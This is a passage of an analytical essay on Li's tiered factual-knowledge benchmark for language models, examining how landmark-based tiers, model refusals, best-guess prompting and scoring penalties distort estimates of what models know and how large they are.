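The procedure works only if, whenever one model answers a question correctly, every larger model does too. When a smaller landmark model gets a question right and a larger one gets it wrong, Li drops the question. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Six models can produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns of right and wrong answers, and only seven of them meet the condition. Li reasons that a larger model should know whatever a smaller one knows, so a reversal suggests an ambiguous question or a faulty answer. It could equally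 mean that the smaller model guessed correctly or that the larger one declined to answer.

Landmarks have an advantage over a stand-in such as citation count because they respond to the actual question. Li drew researchers for T7 from those with 10 to 50 citations, but the median researcher who ended up in T7 has 325, so citation count was evidently a poor guide to the obscurity of many of them.

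The disadvantage is that the tiers depend on the choice of landmarks. The date of the Battle of Hastings is in T3, which means that Qwen 2.5 7B failed to give it, yet so many English documents state that date that it would be one of the easiest facts in the set if ranked by frequency. Five of the six landmarks come from Chinese companies, so the tiers may also overrate the difficulty of some facts that Western developers' training data covers well, and underrate the difficulty of others. Li's tiers are a better record of what these six models could answer than of how rare the facts are.

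### Where the probes come from

The full set has 1,400 probes, 200 in each tier. Li later flagged 89 whose subject was ambiguous or whose answer was wrong, and the published scores use the other 1,311. The original set came from four sources.

| Source | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 166 | 152 | 51 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 401 |
| Wikidata | 6 | 5 | 94 | 111 | 100 | 141 | 100 | 557 |
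| Computer scientists | 0 | 0 | 35 | 51 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 345 |
| Handwritten or from earlier versions | 28 | 43 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The Wikidata probes ask mostly about universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places, which Li sampled by the page views of their Wikipedia articles. The computer scientists come from the bibliographic databases DBLP and OpenAlex, and Li sampled them by citation count. He left out machine learning researchers because training data covers them unusually well. He also removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as arithmetic on dates.

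GPT-5 wrote most of the easy probes. Li told it which tier to aim for, gave it examples from that tier, and rotated the region and subject area from batch to batch. About 82% of its candidates still fell in T1 and T2, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li's explanation is that a model can't write reliable questions beyond its knowledge.

That is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 gets 80% of T5 and 44% of T6 right when someone else writes the questions. It can recall many obscure facts but apparently doesn't produce them when asked to write a question. A model writing freely tends towards what appears most often in its training text, which would also explain why the models that Smith and colleagues tested listed highly cited papers. If a model writes a question about a fact it hasn't learned, it may also invent the answer. Both problems are smaller when the model works from a document,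 as GPT-5.6 Sol did for ElephantBench, but the tester then needs a good way to choose documents.

The tiers are harder to compare because their questions come from different sources. Half the questions in T5 and T7, but none in T1 or T2, are about computer scientists and include an invitation to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Part of the rise in refusals between the easy and hard tiers may therefore come from this invitation rather than from the rarity of the facts. Li could check by comparing refusal rates on the computer scientist questions and the other questions in the same tier.

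### What each tier separates

The next table shows the percentage of each tier that six models got right. None of the six is a landmark.

| Model | Parameters | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 98 | 98 | 64 | 36 | 15 | 6 | 8 |
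| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 98 | 99 | 84 | 71 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 |

T1 is useful mainly for checking that the model works at all. T2 distinguishes among models with fewer than about 27 billion parameters, and T3 and T4 account for most of the separation among models with between 4 billion and several hundred billion. On T5, DeepSeek V3 scores well above Llama 3.3, and GPT-5.5 scores well above DeepSeek V3.

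Li calls T3 the most informative tier because it ranks the models most nearly as the whole set does. That holds for models ranging from tiny to the largest, but T3 is nearly useless for comparing the strongest ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both get 99% of it right, and Opus 4.7 gets 97%. On T6 the three score 67%, 60% and 20% respectively. Testing frontier models therefore has to rely mainly on T5 and T6, where cautious models decline many questions. Li concedes that giving every tier 200 probes was wasteful, and suggests moving some to the informative tiers.

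T7 scores hardly correlate with model size. Gemma 3 4B does better on T7 than Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek V3. SmolLM2-360M, with only 360 million parameters, gets 18% of T7 right, almost as much as GPT-5.5, although it gets only 54% of T2 right. A model that small can't plausibly have stored facts that all six landmarks missed. Its correct answers are more likely guesses, since it answered nearly all of the other 82% wrongly instead of declining. Some T7 questions, such as which country a hill is in, also have few plausible answers. At these scores, T7 isn't a usable measure of knowledge, even though it may be the hardest tier.

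### When a landmark declines

Li's ladder counts a refusal as a miss, so a question can be placed in too high a tier if a landmark declines it but could have answered it. The table below uses each landmark's results from Li's later run of the full test. If the tier assignments had held exactly, each landmark would have answered 100% of its own tier correctly and 0% of the next. The refusal rates are again approximate remainders.

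| Landmark | Own tier | Own tier: right % | Next tier: right % | Next tier: wrong % | Next tier: declined % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | T1 | 94 | 15 | 64 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | T2 | 97 | 31 | 61 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | T3 | 87 | 29 | 62 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | T4 | 72 | 19 | 39 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | T5 | 92 | 21 | 58 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | T6 | 94 | 11 | 24 | 65 |

The tier assignments didn't hold exactly. Qwen3 235B missed more than a quarter of T4, which should contain only questions it had already answered correctly. Half points for vague answers can't explain all of the mismatch, since T2 contains no questions about researchers and the smallest landmark still got 15% of it right. The landmarks may have run in a different mode the second time (the results for Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 are with thinking on), and online services don't always give the same answer to the same question.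 An error in the pipeline is also possible. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical re-analysis of Li's April version, pointed to redundant and inconsistent variables in the code. Whatever the cause, a probe's tier is a noisy label, and it would help to run each landmark several times before assigning one.

Refusals are most common in the top tier, T7. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined about 65% of T7 questions and answered only 24% wrongly, so most T7 questions are there partly because one cautious model didn't answer them. If it knew some of those facts, they belong in T6. One T7 question, about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh, is probably misplaced, since 64% of the 201 models in Li's results answered it correctly.

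Models that rarely decline can help us estimate how many facts are in T7 only because Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer. GPT-5.5 attempted 92% of T7 and got only 20% right. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted 97% and got 24% right. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had known most of what it declined, we would expect these models to know more of it too. So T7 probably consists mainly of very obscure facts, with a minority that are there because of a refusal.

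T5 is more doubtful. Its lower boundary depends on Qwen3 235B, which declined to answer about 42% of the tier's questions. Mixtral 8x22B, an older model with 141 billion parameters, got 42% of T5 right, so smaller models can answer many of the questions that Qwen3 235B missed. Qwen3 235B may have learned fewer of these facts than other models of its size, or it may have known them and declined to answer. Li's calibration line estimates its size at only 83 billion parameters, which fits either explanation. T5 is also the tier in which caution lowers the Claude models' scores most.

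Refusals also affect which questions Li discards. Suppose that Qwen3 32B answers a question correctly, Qwen3 235B could answer correctly but declines, and Kimi K2.5 answers correctly. Li discards the question because the refusal counts as a miss by the larger Qwen model on a question the smaller one got right, although nothing is wrong with the question. Such questions are some of the most useful for studying caution, since the smaller model's success is a reason to suspect that the larger one could have answered correctly. It is unclear how much of the discarded 15% is of this kind.

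One remedy would be to count only wrong answers as misses and set aside any question that a landmark declines. A wrong answer is much better evidence that the model can't recall the fact. But wrong answers make up only about 27% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses on T7, so the tier would lose nearly three-quarters of those probes. More of the remaining probes would be questions that models tend to guess at, such as founding years.

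An easier remedy is to choose landmarks that seldom decline to answer. GPT-4.1 attempted 98% of T7, and MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters, attempted about 92% of T5. Lucky guesses by these landmarks cause the opposite error, putting a question in too low a tier or getting it thrown out. That error is easier to control, because a tester can ask the same question in several wordings and require the landmark to answer correctly each time, whereas repeating a question to a model that keeps declining may reveal nothing.

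## Does asking for a best guess recover what a refusal hides?

When a model declines a probe, the tester can ask again and insist on a best guess, request an answer with a probability attached, or offer several answers to choose from. The tester can also ask many times, or let the model think first. Li tried only letting the model think first, and lists whether prompting can recover refused answers as an open question.

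Two experiments put the same questions to the same models under different instructions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on questions with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B with instructions either to answer only above a stated confidence level or to give its best answer regardless. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

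| Questions | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 true/false logic questions | True or false only | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| | "Unknown" also offered | 59 | 6 | 35 |
| 2,000 four-option questions | Four options only | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| | "Unknown" also offered | 83 | 14 | 2 |
| 2,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Answer only if confident enough | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| | Best guess, do not abstain | at least 46 | at most 44 | 11 |
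| 500 search-engine questions (NQ-Open) | Answer only if confident enough | 15 | 42 | 43 |
| | Best guess, do not abstain | at least 15 | at most 55 | 30 |

The first four rows are averages over three models. The best-guess rows give limits because Terven and colleagues filtered those answers. The number of right answers that passed the filter is a minimum for the total number of right answers.

### Permission to decline

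Li's computer scientist probes all ended with a sentence inviting the model to admit it didn't know the person, so the effect of that sentence on the refusal rates he measured is unknown.

On Ling and colleagues' true/false questions, offering "Unknown" as an option prevented about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 20 right ones. When the team repeated the questions that models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After allowing for lucky guesses, they could solve roughly a third of the questions they had declined. Ling and colleagues stress that third, but the models seem to have been unable to solve the other two-thirds.

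Models chose the "Unknown" option almost as often when the researchers replaced its label with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

These are logic questions, though. Each gives some statements and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, and "neither follows" can be a valid answer. A model that picks "Unknown" may therefore be answering that the statements don't settle the conclusion, rather than admitting ignorance. When asked why they had picked it, the models gave the question, rather than their own ability, as the reason at least 94.6% of the time. On the four-option questions, which include school science and medicine and are closer to factual probes, the extra option attracted only 2% of answers. But the models got 85% of those questions right without it, so they had little reason to decline. The loss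 from Li's invitation could fall anywhere between these two results. He could easily measure it by asking the same 345 probes with and without the sentence.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how often a model declines. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), adding a turn in which the assistant had confidently stated an answer lowered one model's refusal rate by 31.9 percentage points, while adding a turn in which the user insisted on a claim raised another model's rate by 41.3 points. The models were given search results, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to closed-book probes, but the effects are still a good reason to ask every probe in a fresh conversation.

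### Insisting on an answer

The best-guess instruction in Terven and colleagues' experiment read: "Give your best short answer, even if uncertain. Do not abstain." It raised the attempt rate from 79% to 89% on the trivia questions and from 57% to 70% on the search-engine questions. The other questions still got no usable answer, though some of those replies may have been empty or cut short. The instruction was also a little confused, since it mentioned that the model could reply "IDK" when permitted.

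Terven and colleagues don't report how many of the extra answers were right, which is what we'd most like to know. Their purpose was to decide which answers to show a user. The limits in the table allow for either a real gain in right answers or almost none. The two instructions also came with different worked examples, one of which showed the model declining, so the difference isn't purely due to the request for a guess.

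A milder instruction may be enough to get models to answer. When Calderon and colleagues asked models to give only the answer, fewer than 5% of the replies were partly right, unattempted or impossible to grade. Their 13 models included GPT-5 mini, which declined to answer most of Li's T5 questions. The facts they tested all come from Wikipedia and are probably easier than those in T5, so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to the wording.

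Calderon and colleagues also compared questions worded much like the source text with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. So for a clear question, the phrasing may matter less than the instructions about declining.

A forced guess still tests recall, because the model has to produce the answer unaided. The new error is the lucky guess.

### Asking for a probability

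If each model gives an answer and an estimated probability that the answer is right, a cautious model can give a low probability instead of declining to answer. The tester can then apply one threshold to every model rather than accept each model's own threshold for answering. This works only if the stated probabilities track accuracy.

Terven and colleagues' results are discouraging on that point. On 200 of the trivia questions, they raised the confidence that the instruction required from 0.60 to 0.95. The attempt rate barely moved, from 78% to 75%. At 0.95, a model with an accurate sense of its own chances would get at most about 5% of its attempts wrong, and Qwen3-14B got 43% wrong. (The grader accepted only exact matches with listed answers, so it overcounted errors, but not by nearly enough to close that gap.)

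They had more success when they separately showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and scored the answer by comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next output. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time on the trivia questions and 65% of the time on the search-engine questions, compared with 50% by chance. But the scores were too high. When the team rescaled them using 500 questions with known answers, only two of the 2,000 trivia answers scored above 0.85.

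This check tests whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one. It also needs the probabilities of individual words, which some closed services don't provide.

### Offering a choice of answers

Multiple choice tests recognition rather than recall, and a model can evidently recognise an answer that it fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With four options to choose from, none of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions, and nine did better.

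A cautious model may also be more willing to pick an option than to supply a name itself, so multiple-choice questions could reveal knowledge that a refusal hides. But random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, and a model can do better by ruling out implausible options. A multiple-choice score is also weaker evidence of how much a model has stored, because stating a founding year takes about 9 bits of information by Li's estimate, while picking one of four years takes 2.

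*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a useful check for guessing. Each question has a right answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. In a second version, another wrong answer replaces the right one, so abstaining becomes the only correct response. The researchers put 194 questions to eight models, three times in each version. A model that chose the right answer because it knew it should abstain when that answer is removed. A model that was choosing the most plausible option will probably choose another. But a cautious model may abstain in both versions, which again hides whether it knows the answer.

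### Asking the same question many times

Li asked each probe once, at the setting that makes a model's output least variable. Asking repeatedly at a more variable setting might get an occasional answer from a model that is close to its threshold for answering, but it won't help with a model that declines every time.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, who wanted to know whether models hold facts that they don't state. They define knowledge through ranking. Take a question, a set of right answers (including different wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score using information from the model. Knowledge of the fact is then

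*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of generating it ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, so *K* was 0.375. Scoring by the probability that the model would judge the answer true gave a *K* of 0.625. A score read from the model's internal activity ranked all eight pairs correctly, so *K* was 1.

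Gekhman and colleagues call the first two kinds of score external because they use only the probabilities of the model's output. They call the third internal. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher *K* than any external one. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity.

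The internal score gave a higher *K* in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40% relative to the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the models to state a probability in words or numbers worked poorly.

On average, the models' first-choice answers were right on 21.2% of questions, and taking the most frequent of the 1,000 sampled answers raised that only to 22.0%. At least one answer was right on 44.3% of questions, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that many of these may be guesses. They are surely right, because a model that picked at random among 20 plausible countries would name the correct one at least once in 100 tries 99% of the time. Repeating a question therefore adds little if the tester takes the most common answer, and accepting any right answer makes the result much noisier.

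On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. This is the strongest evidence here that failing to answer doesn't prove ignorance, but it doesn't show that refusals hide knowledge, because the study covered wrong answers rather than refusals. Ranking supplied answers is also closer to recognition than recall, and the method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

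### Letting the model think first

Li compared 30 pairs of results, each from one model with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average change was a gain of 2.3 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though Li calls the effect a flat bonus. On his calibration line, a gain of 17.3 points corresponds to twelve times as many parameters, and a loss of 11.0 to about one-fifth as many. A model has the same parameters in both modes, so a tester should compare models in the same mode and report which mode was used.

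Li attributes the losses mostly to more refusals. That fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused far more T5 questions with thinking on. He gives the same explanation for the smaller losses of Grok 4.20 and Xiaomi's MiMo models, but did not test it for them.

A rival explanation is that thinking itself may help models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 2,000 factual questions up to 100 times each, with and without thinking. Thinking helped every model on both sets of questions, and it helped about as much on simple questions as on those that needed several steps. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Another part came from recalling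 related facts. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

But the facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. On the same set, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Models recall more false facts on harder questions, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Thinking could therefore lower a score by causing more wrong answers rather than more refusals. Li's published shares of right and wrong answers would show which happened to Grok and MiMo.

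The gains from thinking may partly reflect more willingness to answer in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined most of the T5 to T7 probes that it missed in Li's test. But Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever declined there and also improved with thinking, so thinking does seem to help recall, at least for some models. Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest this, since thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model hadn't stored, but a far larger share of those it had.

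### Is a forced guess evidence of knowledge?

One view is that a best guess reveals partial knowledge that a refusal hides. A model that would answer 60% of some group of questions correctly has some knowledge about them. Even a wrong guess can be informative, since a model that dates Eliot, Maine, to 1812 instead of 1810 may have more knowledge than one that answers 1650. Another view is that asking for a guess changes the behaviour under study, because the model wouldn't normally give that answer, and that some of the correct guesses will be luck.

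Whether to ask for a best guess depends partly on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a model will treat its users should leave its caution in place. For someone comparing the knowledge stored in models, the remaining objection is that guesses add noise, and that can be tested.

The tester first asks every question under an ordinary instruction, then repeats each one the model declines in a fresh conversation, asking for its single best answer. The tester compares the model's score on these answers with two baselines. The first always gives the most common answer, such as the most frequent country for hills or the most frequent founding year for towns in Maine. The second, which is harder to beat, is the same model's score when the name is removed from the question, so that it has to date "a town in Maine". If the model does much better with the name than without it, the name must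 have brought out something it had learned about that town.

Suppose a model declines 100 founding-year questions, of which guessing alone would get 2 right. If the model gets 30 right when asked for its best guess, most of those answers must reflect knowledge. If it gets 3 right, the refusals hid almost no knowledge that a direct request can recover. Founding years suit this test better than countries, where guessing might get 20 right and a score of 30 would be much less convincing.

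Asking for a best guess may also change how the model answers, so the tester needs a second comparison. The tester repeats the probes that the model answered the first time, now with the best-guess instruction, and reruns some of them with the original instruction to measure how much accuracy varies between runs. If accuracy falls by more than that variation under the best-guess instruction, the instruction is interfering with recall, and the forced answers understate what the model knows.

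Ling and colleagues' rerun comes closest to the first comparison, with 66% of answers right where random guessing would get 50%, but it tested logic rather than rare facts. Neither Li nor Terven and colleagues report this comparison for the questions their models declined. Until someone does, a best-guess run is most useful alongside the ordinary run, with right, wrong and declined answers shown for both. High accuracy on the forced answers would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but low accuracy would be weaker evidence of ignorance, because a model can fail to produce a fact in 1,000 attempts and still rank it first among candidate answers.

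## How should refusals, wrong answers and lucky guesses be scored?

Once a model has replied to every probe, the tester has a count of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and needs a rule for combining them. Most rules give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a refusal. They differ in the score for a wrong answer, written λ, which is zero or negative. If a model gives *R* right and *W* wrong answers to *n* probes, then

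score = 100 × (*R* + λ*W*) / *n*.

The two hypothetical models from earlier have learned the same 60 facts out of 100. Model A answers every question, while the cautious model B declines 55, including 17 it could have answered.

| Rule | Model A (60 right, 40 wrong) | Model B (43 right, 2 wrong, 55 declined) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (share correct) | 60 | 43 |
| λ = −0.25 | 50 | 42.5 |
| λ = −0.5 | 40 | 42 |
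| λ = −1 | 20 | 41 |
| λ = −9 | −300 | 25 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 60% | 96% |
| F-score (explained below) | 60% | 59% |

A good measure of knowledge would give A and B the same score. With a penalty, they tie only when 60 + 40λ = 43 + 2λ, which gives λ = −17/38, or about −0.45. That value depends on both models. A gave 55 answers that B withheld, and 17 of them (31%) were right, so the models tie at the penalty that gives an answer with a 31% chance of being right an expected score of zero.

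Other pairs tie at other values of λ, so no single value can correct for caution across a whole set of models. On T5, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 36 fewer right answers per 100 than Opus 4.6 and only 3 fewer wrong ones, so the two would tie at λ = −12. On T7, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 got about the same share right, so they tie at λ = 0, and any penalty puts Fable 5 far ahead because it gave many fewer wrong answers.

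### When answering pays

A model with a chance *p* of being right expects to score *p* + (1 − *p*)λ by answering and 0 by declining. Answering is worthwhile when the first number is positive, which means when

*p* > |λ| / (1 + |λ|).

At λ = 0, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above zero. The break-even confidence is 20% at λ = −0.25, 33% at −0.5, 50% at −1 and 90% at −9. A model's total score is positive when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the same threshold. Wei and colleagues give λ = −9 as an example in the paper that introduced SimpleQA, and none of the models they tested got 90% of its attempts right.

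A tester could instead give points for declining, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four well-known benchmarks and finds that none does. If a refusal earns *r* points and a wrong answer earns 0, answering is worthwhile when *p* is above *r*, so half a point for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as λ = −1. These two schemes also rank models identically, because one is a rescaling of the other. Rewarding refusals therefore has the same drawback as penalising errors if the aim is to measure knowledge.

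These incentives can affect a model's replies only if the model knows about them, either from training or from the prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs *SimpleQA Verified* with a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says that wrong answers carry no penalty. The prompt for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, says that it is better to admit not knowing than to "get the wrong answer", as quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026). A cautious model would probably attempt many more questions under the first prompt, so its results on the two benchmarks aren't comparable even where the grading is similar.

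### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA reports accuracy on attempted questions as well as the share of all questions answered correctly. Accuracy on attempts favors a selective model, as B's 96% shows, because it leaves out the questions the model refuses. A third model that knew only 10 of the 100 facts, and answered only those, would get 100%.

Comparing two models only on the probes both attempted is fairer. A and B both attempted 45, and each got 43 right, which correctly shows no difference between them. But those 45 were the probes B was confident enough to answer. If A knew a different set of 60 facts, many of them would be among the probes B declined, and the comparison would favour B.

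To get a single number, Wei and colleagues suggest the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share correct and accuracy on attempts. It works out as

F = 2*R* / (*n* + number attempted).

A and B have almost the same F-score, but only by coincidence. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that answers everything and gets 30% right. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets the same F-score with only 19% correct overall, so the F-score treats different amounts of demonstrated knowledge as equal. It also rewards some guessing. One more answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 60% gains from answers it is 31% sure of, and a model with an F-score of 20% gains from answers it is 11% sure of. Weaker models therefore have more reason to guess. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score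 has a loophole, and describe a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the single-number rule without one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty, with λ = −1, for 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its Omniscience Index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. An answer that is accurate but not detailed enough counts as partly correct and scores 0.

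In Jackson and colleagues' results from November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% right and Claude Opus 4.1 got 36%, but Opus 4.1 had the highest index of the 36 models, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which puts its index at about −10. The same calculation gives Claude Haiku 4.5 about −6, so it ranks above GPT-5 despite getting only 16% right. They note that a model that declined every question would score 0 and come fourth.

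That ranking makes sense for someone choosing a model for work where errors would have serious consequences, which is the index's purpose, but it doesn't rank models by knowledge. Jackson and colleagues report the share of questions answered correctly as a measure of knowledge, but their prompt encourages refusals, so that share will understate what cautious models know. The prompt and the penalty also don't quite match. The prompt asks the model to answer only if it is confident, without giving a number, while under λ = −1 a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A model that takes "confident" to mean 80% sure will lose points by following the instruction.

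### Reporting a range

The simplest remedy is to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a published implementation of both benchmarks, reports the share of each, along with accuracy on attempts and the F-score, so readers can apply a different penalty.

The three shares also give a range for what the model could have answered correctly. The lower end assumes that the model knew none of the facts it declined to give, and the upper end assumes it knew all of them. B's range is the 43 to 98 mentioned earlier, and A's is 60 at both ends. Since 60 lies within B's range, the results don't show which model knows more. Reporting the range would avoid both of the errors that a single score can cause.

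The table applies this to Li's July results by adding each model's average refusal rate across the seven tiers to its score. The refusal rates are again approximate.

| Model | Right (%) | Right or declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 84 |

GPT-5.5 could answer more of these probes than GPT-4.1, even allowing for refusals. The ranges for the Claude models are so wide that, on these figures, each could be ahead of GPT-5.5 or behind it.

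The upper ends are surely too high. Fable 5's range on T7 runs from 20% to 80%, yet no model that Li tested got more than about 28% of that tier right. A tester can narrow the range by asking for best guesses on the declined probes. If B got 17 of its 55 declined probes right without luck, its range would shrink to a single value of 60.

### Taking out lucky guesses

The lower end of the range has its own problem, because some right answers are luck. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses on all the others, with a chance *c* of being right each time. It will get a share

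*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

right. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction,

*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about which country a hill is in and gets 44 right, and a guess succeeds 20% of the time. Then *k*, the share of answers the model knew, is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.30. The model knew about 30 answers and guessed about 14 of the other 70 correctly. If the questions asked for founding years and a guess succeeded 2% of the time, the same 44 right answers would imply that the model knew about 43.

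This formula assumes that the model never declines. For a model that does decline, the tester can work from the wrong answers instead. If every wrong answer is a failed guess, then *W* wrong answers imply about *W* × *c* / (1 − *c*) lucky ones, and the corrected count is

*R* − *W* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

This is a penalty rule with λ = −*c* / (1 − *c*). If guesses succeed 20% of the time (*c* = 0.2), the penalty that corrects for luck is −0.25. For four-option multiple choice it is −1/3, and for founding years it is only about −0.02. A penalty of −1 would correct for luck only if guesses succeeded half the time, as on true/false questions. The large penalties in common use are therefore much larger than needed to remove luck from a score, and they punish unreliability.

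The correction can change scores a lot on the hardest probes. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored 20% on T7, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 72% of the tier and Fable 5 to only 20%. If we treat the 18% that the tiny SmolLM2-360M scored on T7 as the success rate of a guess, the correction lowers GPT-5.5's score by about 16 points, to around 4%, and Fable 5's by about 4 points, to around 16%.

Those two figures illustrate the method and shouldn't count as findings, because several of its assumptions fail here. The formula uses one value of *c* for every question, but T7 mixes countries with people and years, which are harder to guess. A model may decline the hard-to-guess questions and attempt the easy ones, which would raise its rate of lucky answers. The formula also treats every wrong answer as a blind guess, so it subtracts too much when a model confuses two towns with the same name, because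 that answer had almost no chance of being right by luck. Finally, it ignores partial knowledge, although a model that knows which century a town dates from will guess the year better than one that doesn't.

A tester should therefore estimate *c* separately for each type of question, for example from the same model's answers when the subject's name is left out. Li's questions about computer scientists need their own estimate because an answer that gives only the right subfield earns half a point. Of the 345 researchers, 62 work mainly in computer security. A program that always answered "computer security" would earn half a point on each of those, or 9% of the available points.

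### The dispute over the floor

Li's estimates of model size show how much a scoring rule can matter. In the April 2026 version of his paper, he set λ = −1 because he found that it gave the closest fit between scores and the sizes of open-weight models. With that penalty, a model gets a negative score in any tier where it gives more wrong answers than right ones. Li wrote that he kept these negative scores so that a model's bluffing would show in its total, but his code replaced them with zero, a step known as flooring.

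Sturb and LawrenceC found the mismatch when they reproduced his results for their re-analysis. To see why it matters, we can score two models at λ = −1 using each model's approximate shares of right and wrong answers from the July results.

| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | Mean | Mean with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96 | 96 | 28 | −28 | −70 | −87 | −83 | −7 | 31 |
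| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 36 | −52 | 66 | 74 |

The floor adds 38 points to Gemma's score and 7 to GPT-5.5's. Small models gain most because they answer nearly everything and get most questions in the hard tiers wrong. Raising their scores flattens the calibration line. In the July data at λ = −1, each tenfold increase in parameters adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it. A closed model that scores 10 points above another is therefore estimated to be 4 times as large with the floor, but 2.2 times without it. The effect is greatest for the strongest closed models, whose scores lie at or beyond the end of the line.

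The floor also hid what models knew about the hardest facts. In the April version, only two of 188 models scored above 1% on T7, and Li took this as a sign that the tier was beyond any existing model. As the table shows, GPT-5.5 would have scored zero on T7 even though it got about 20% right. In the revision, Li calls the earlier claim a scoring artefact.

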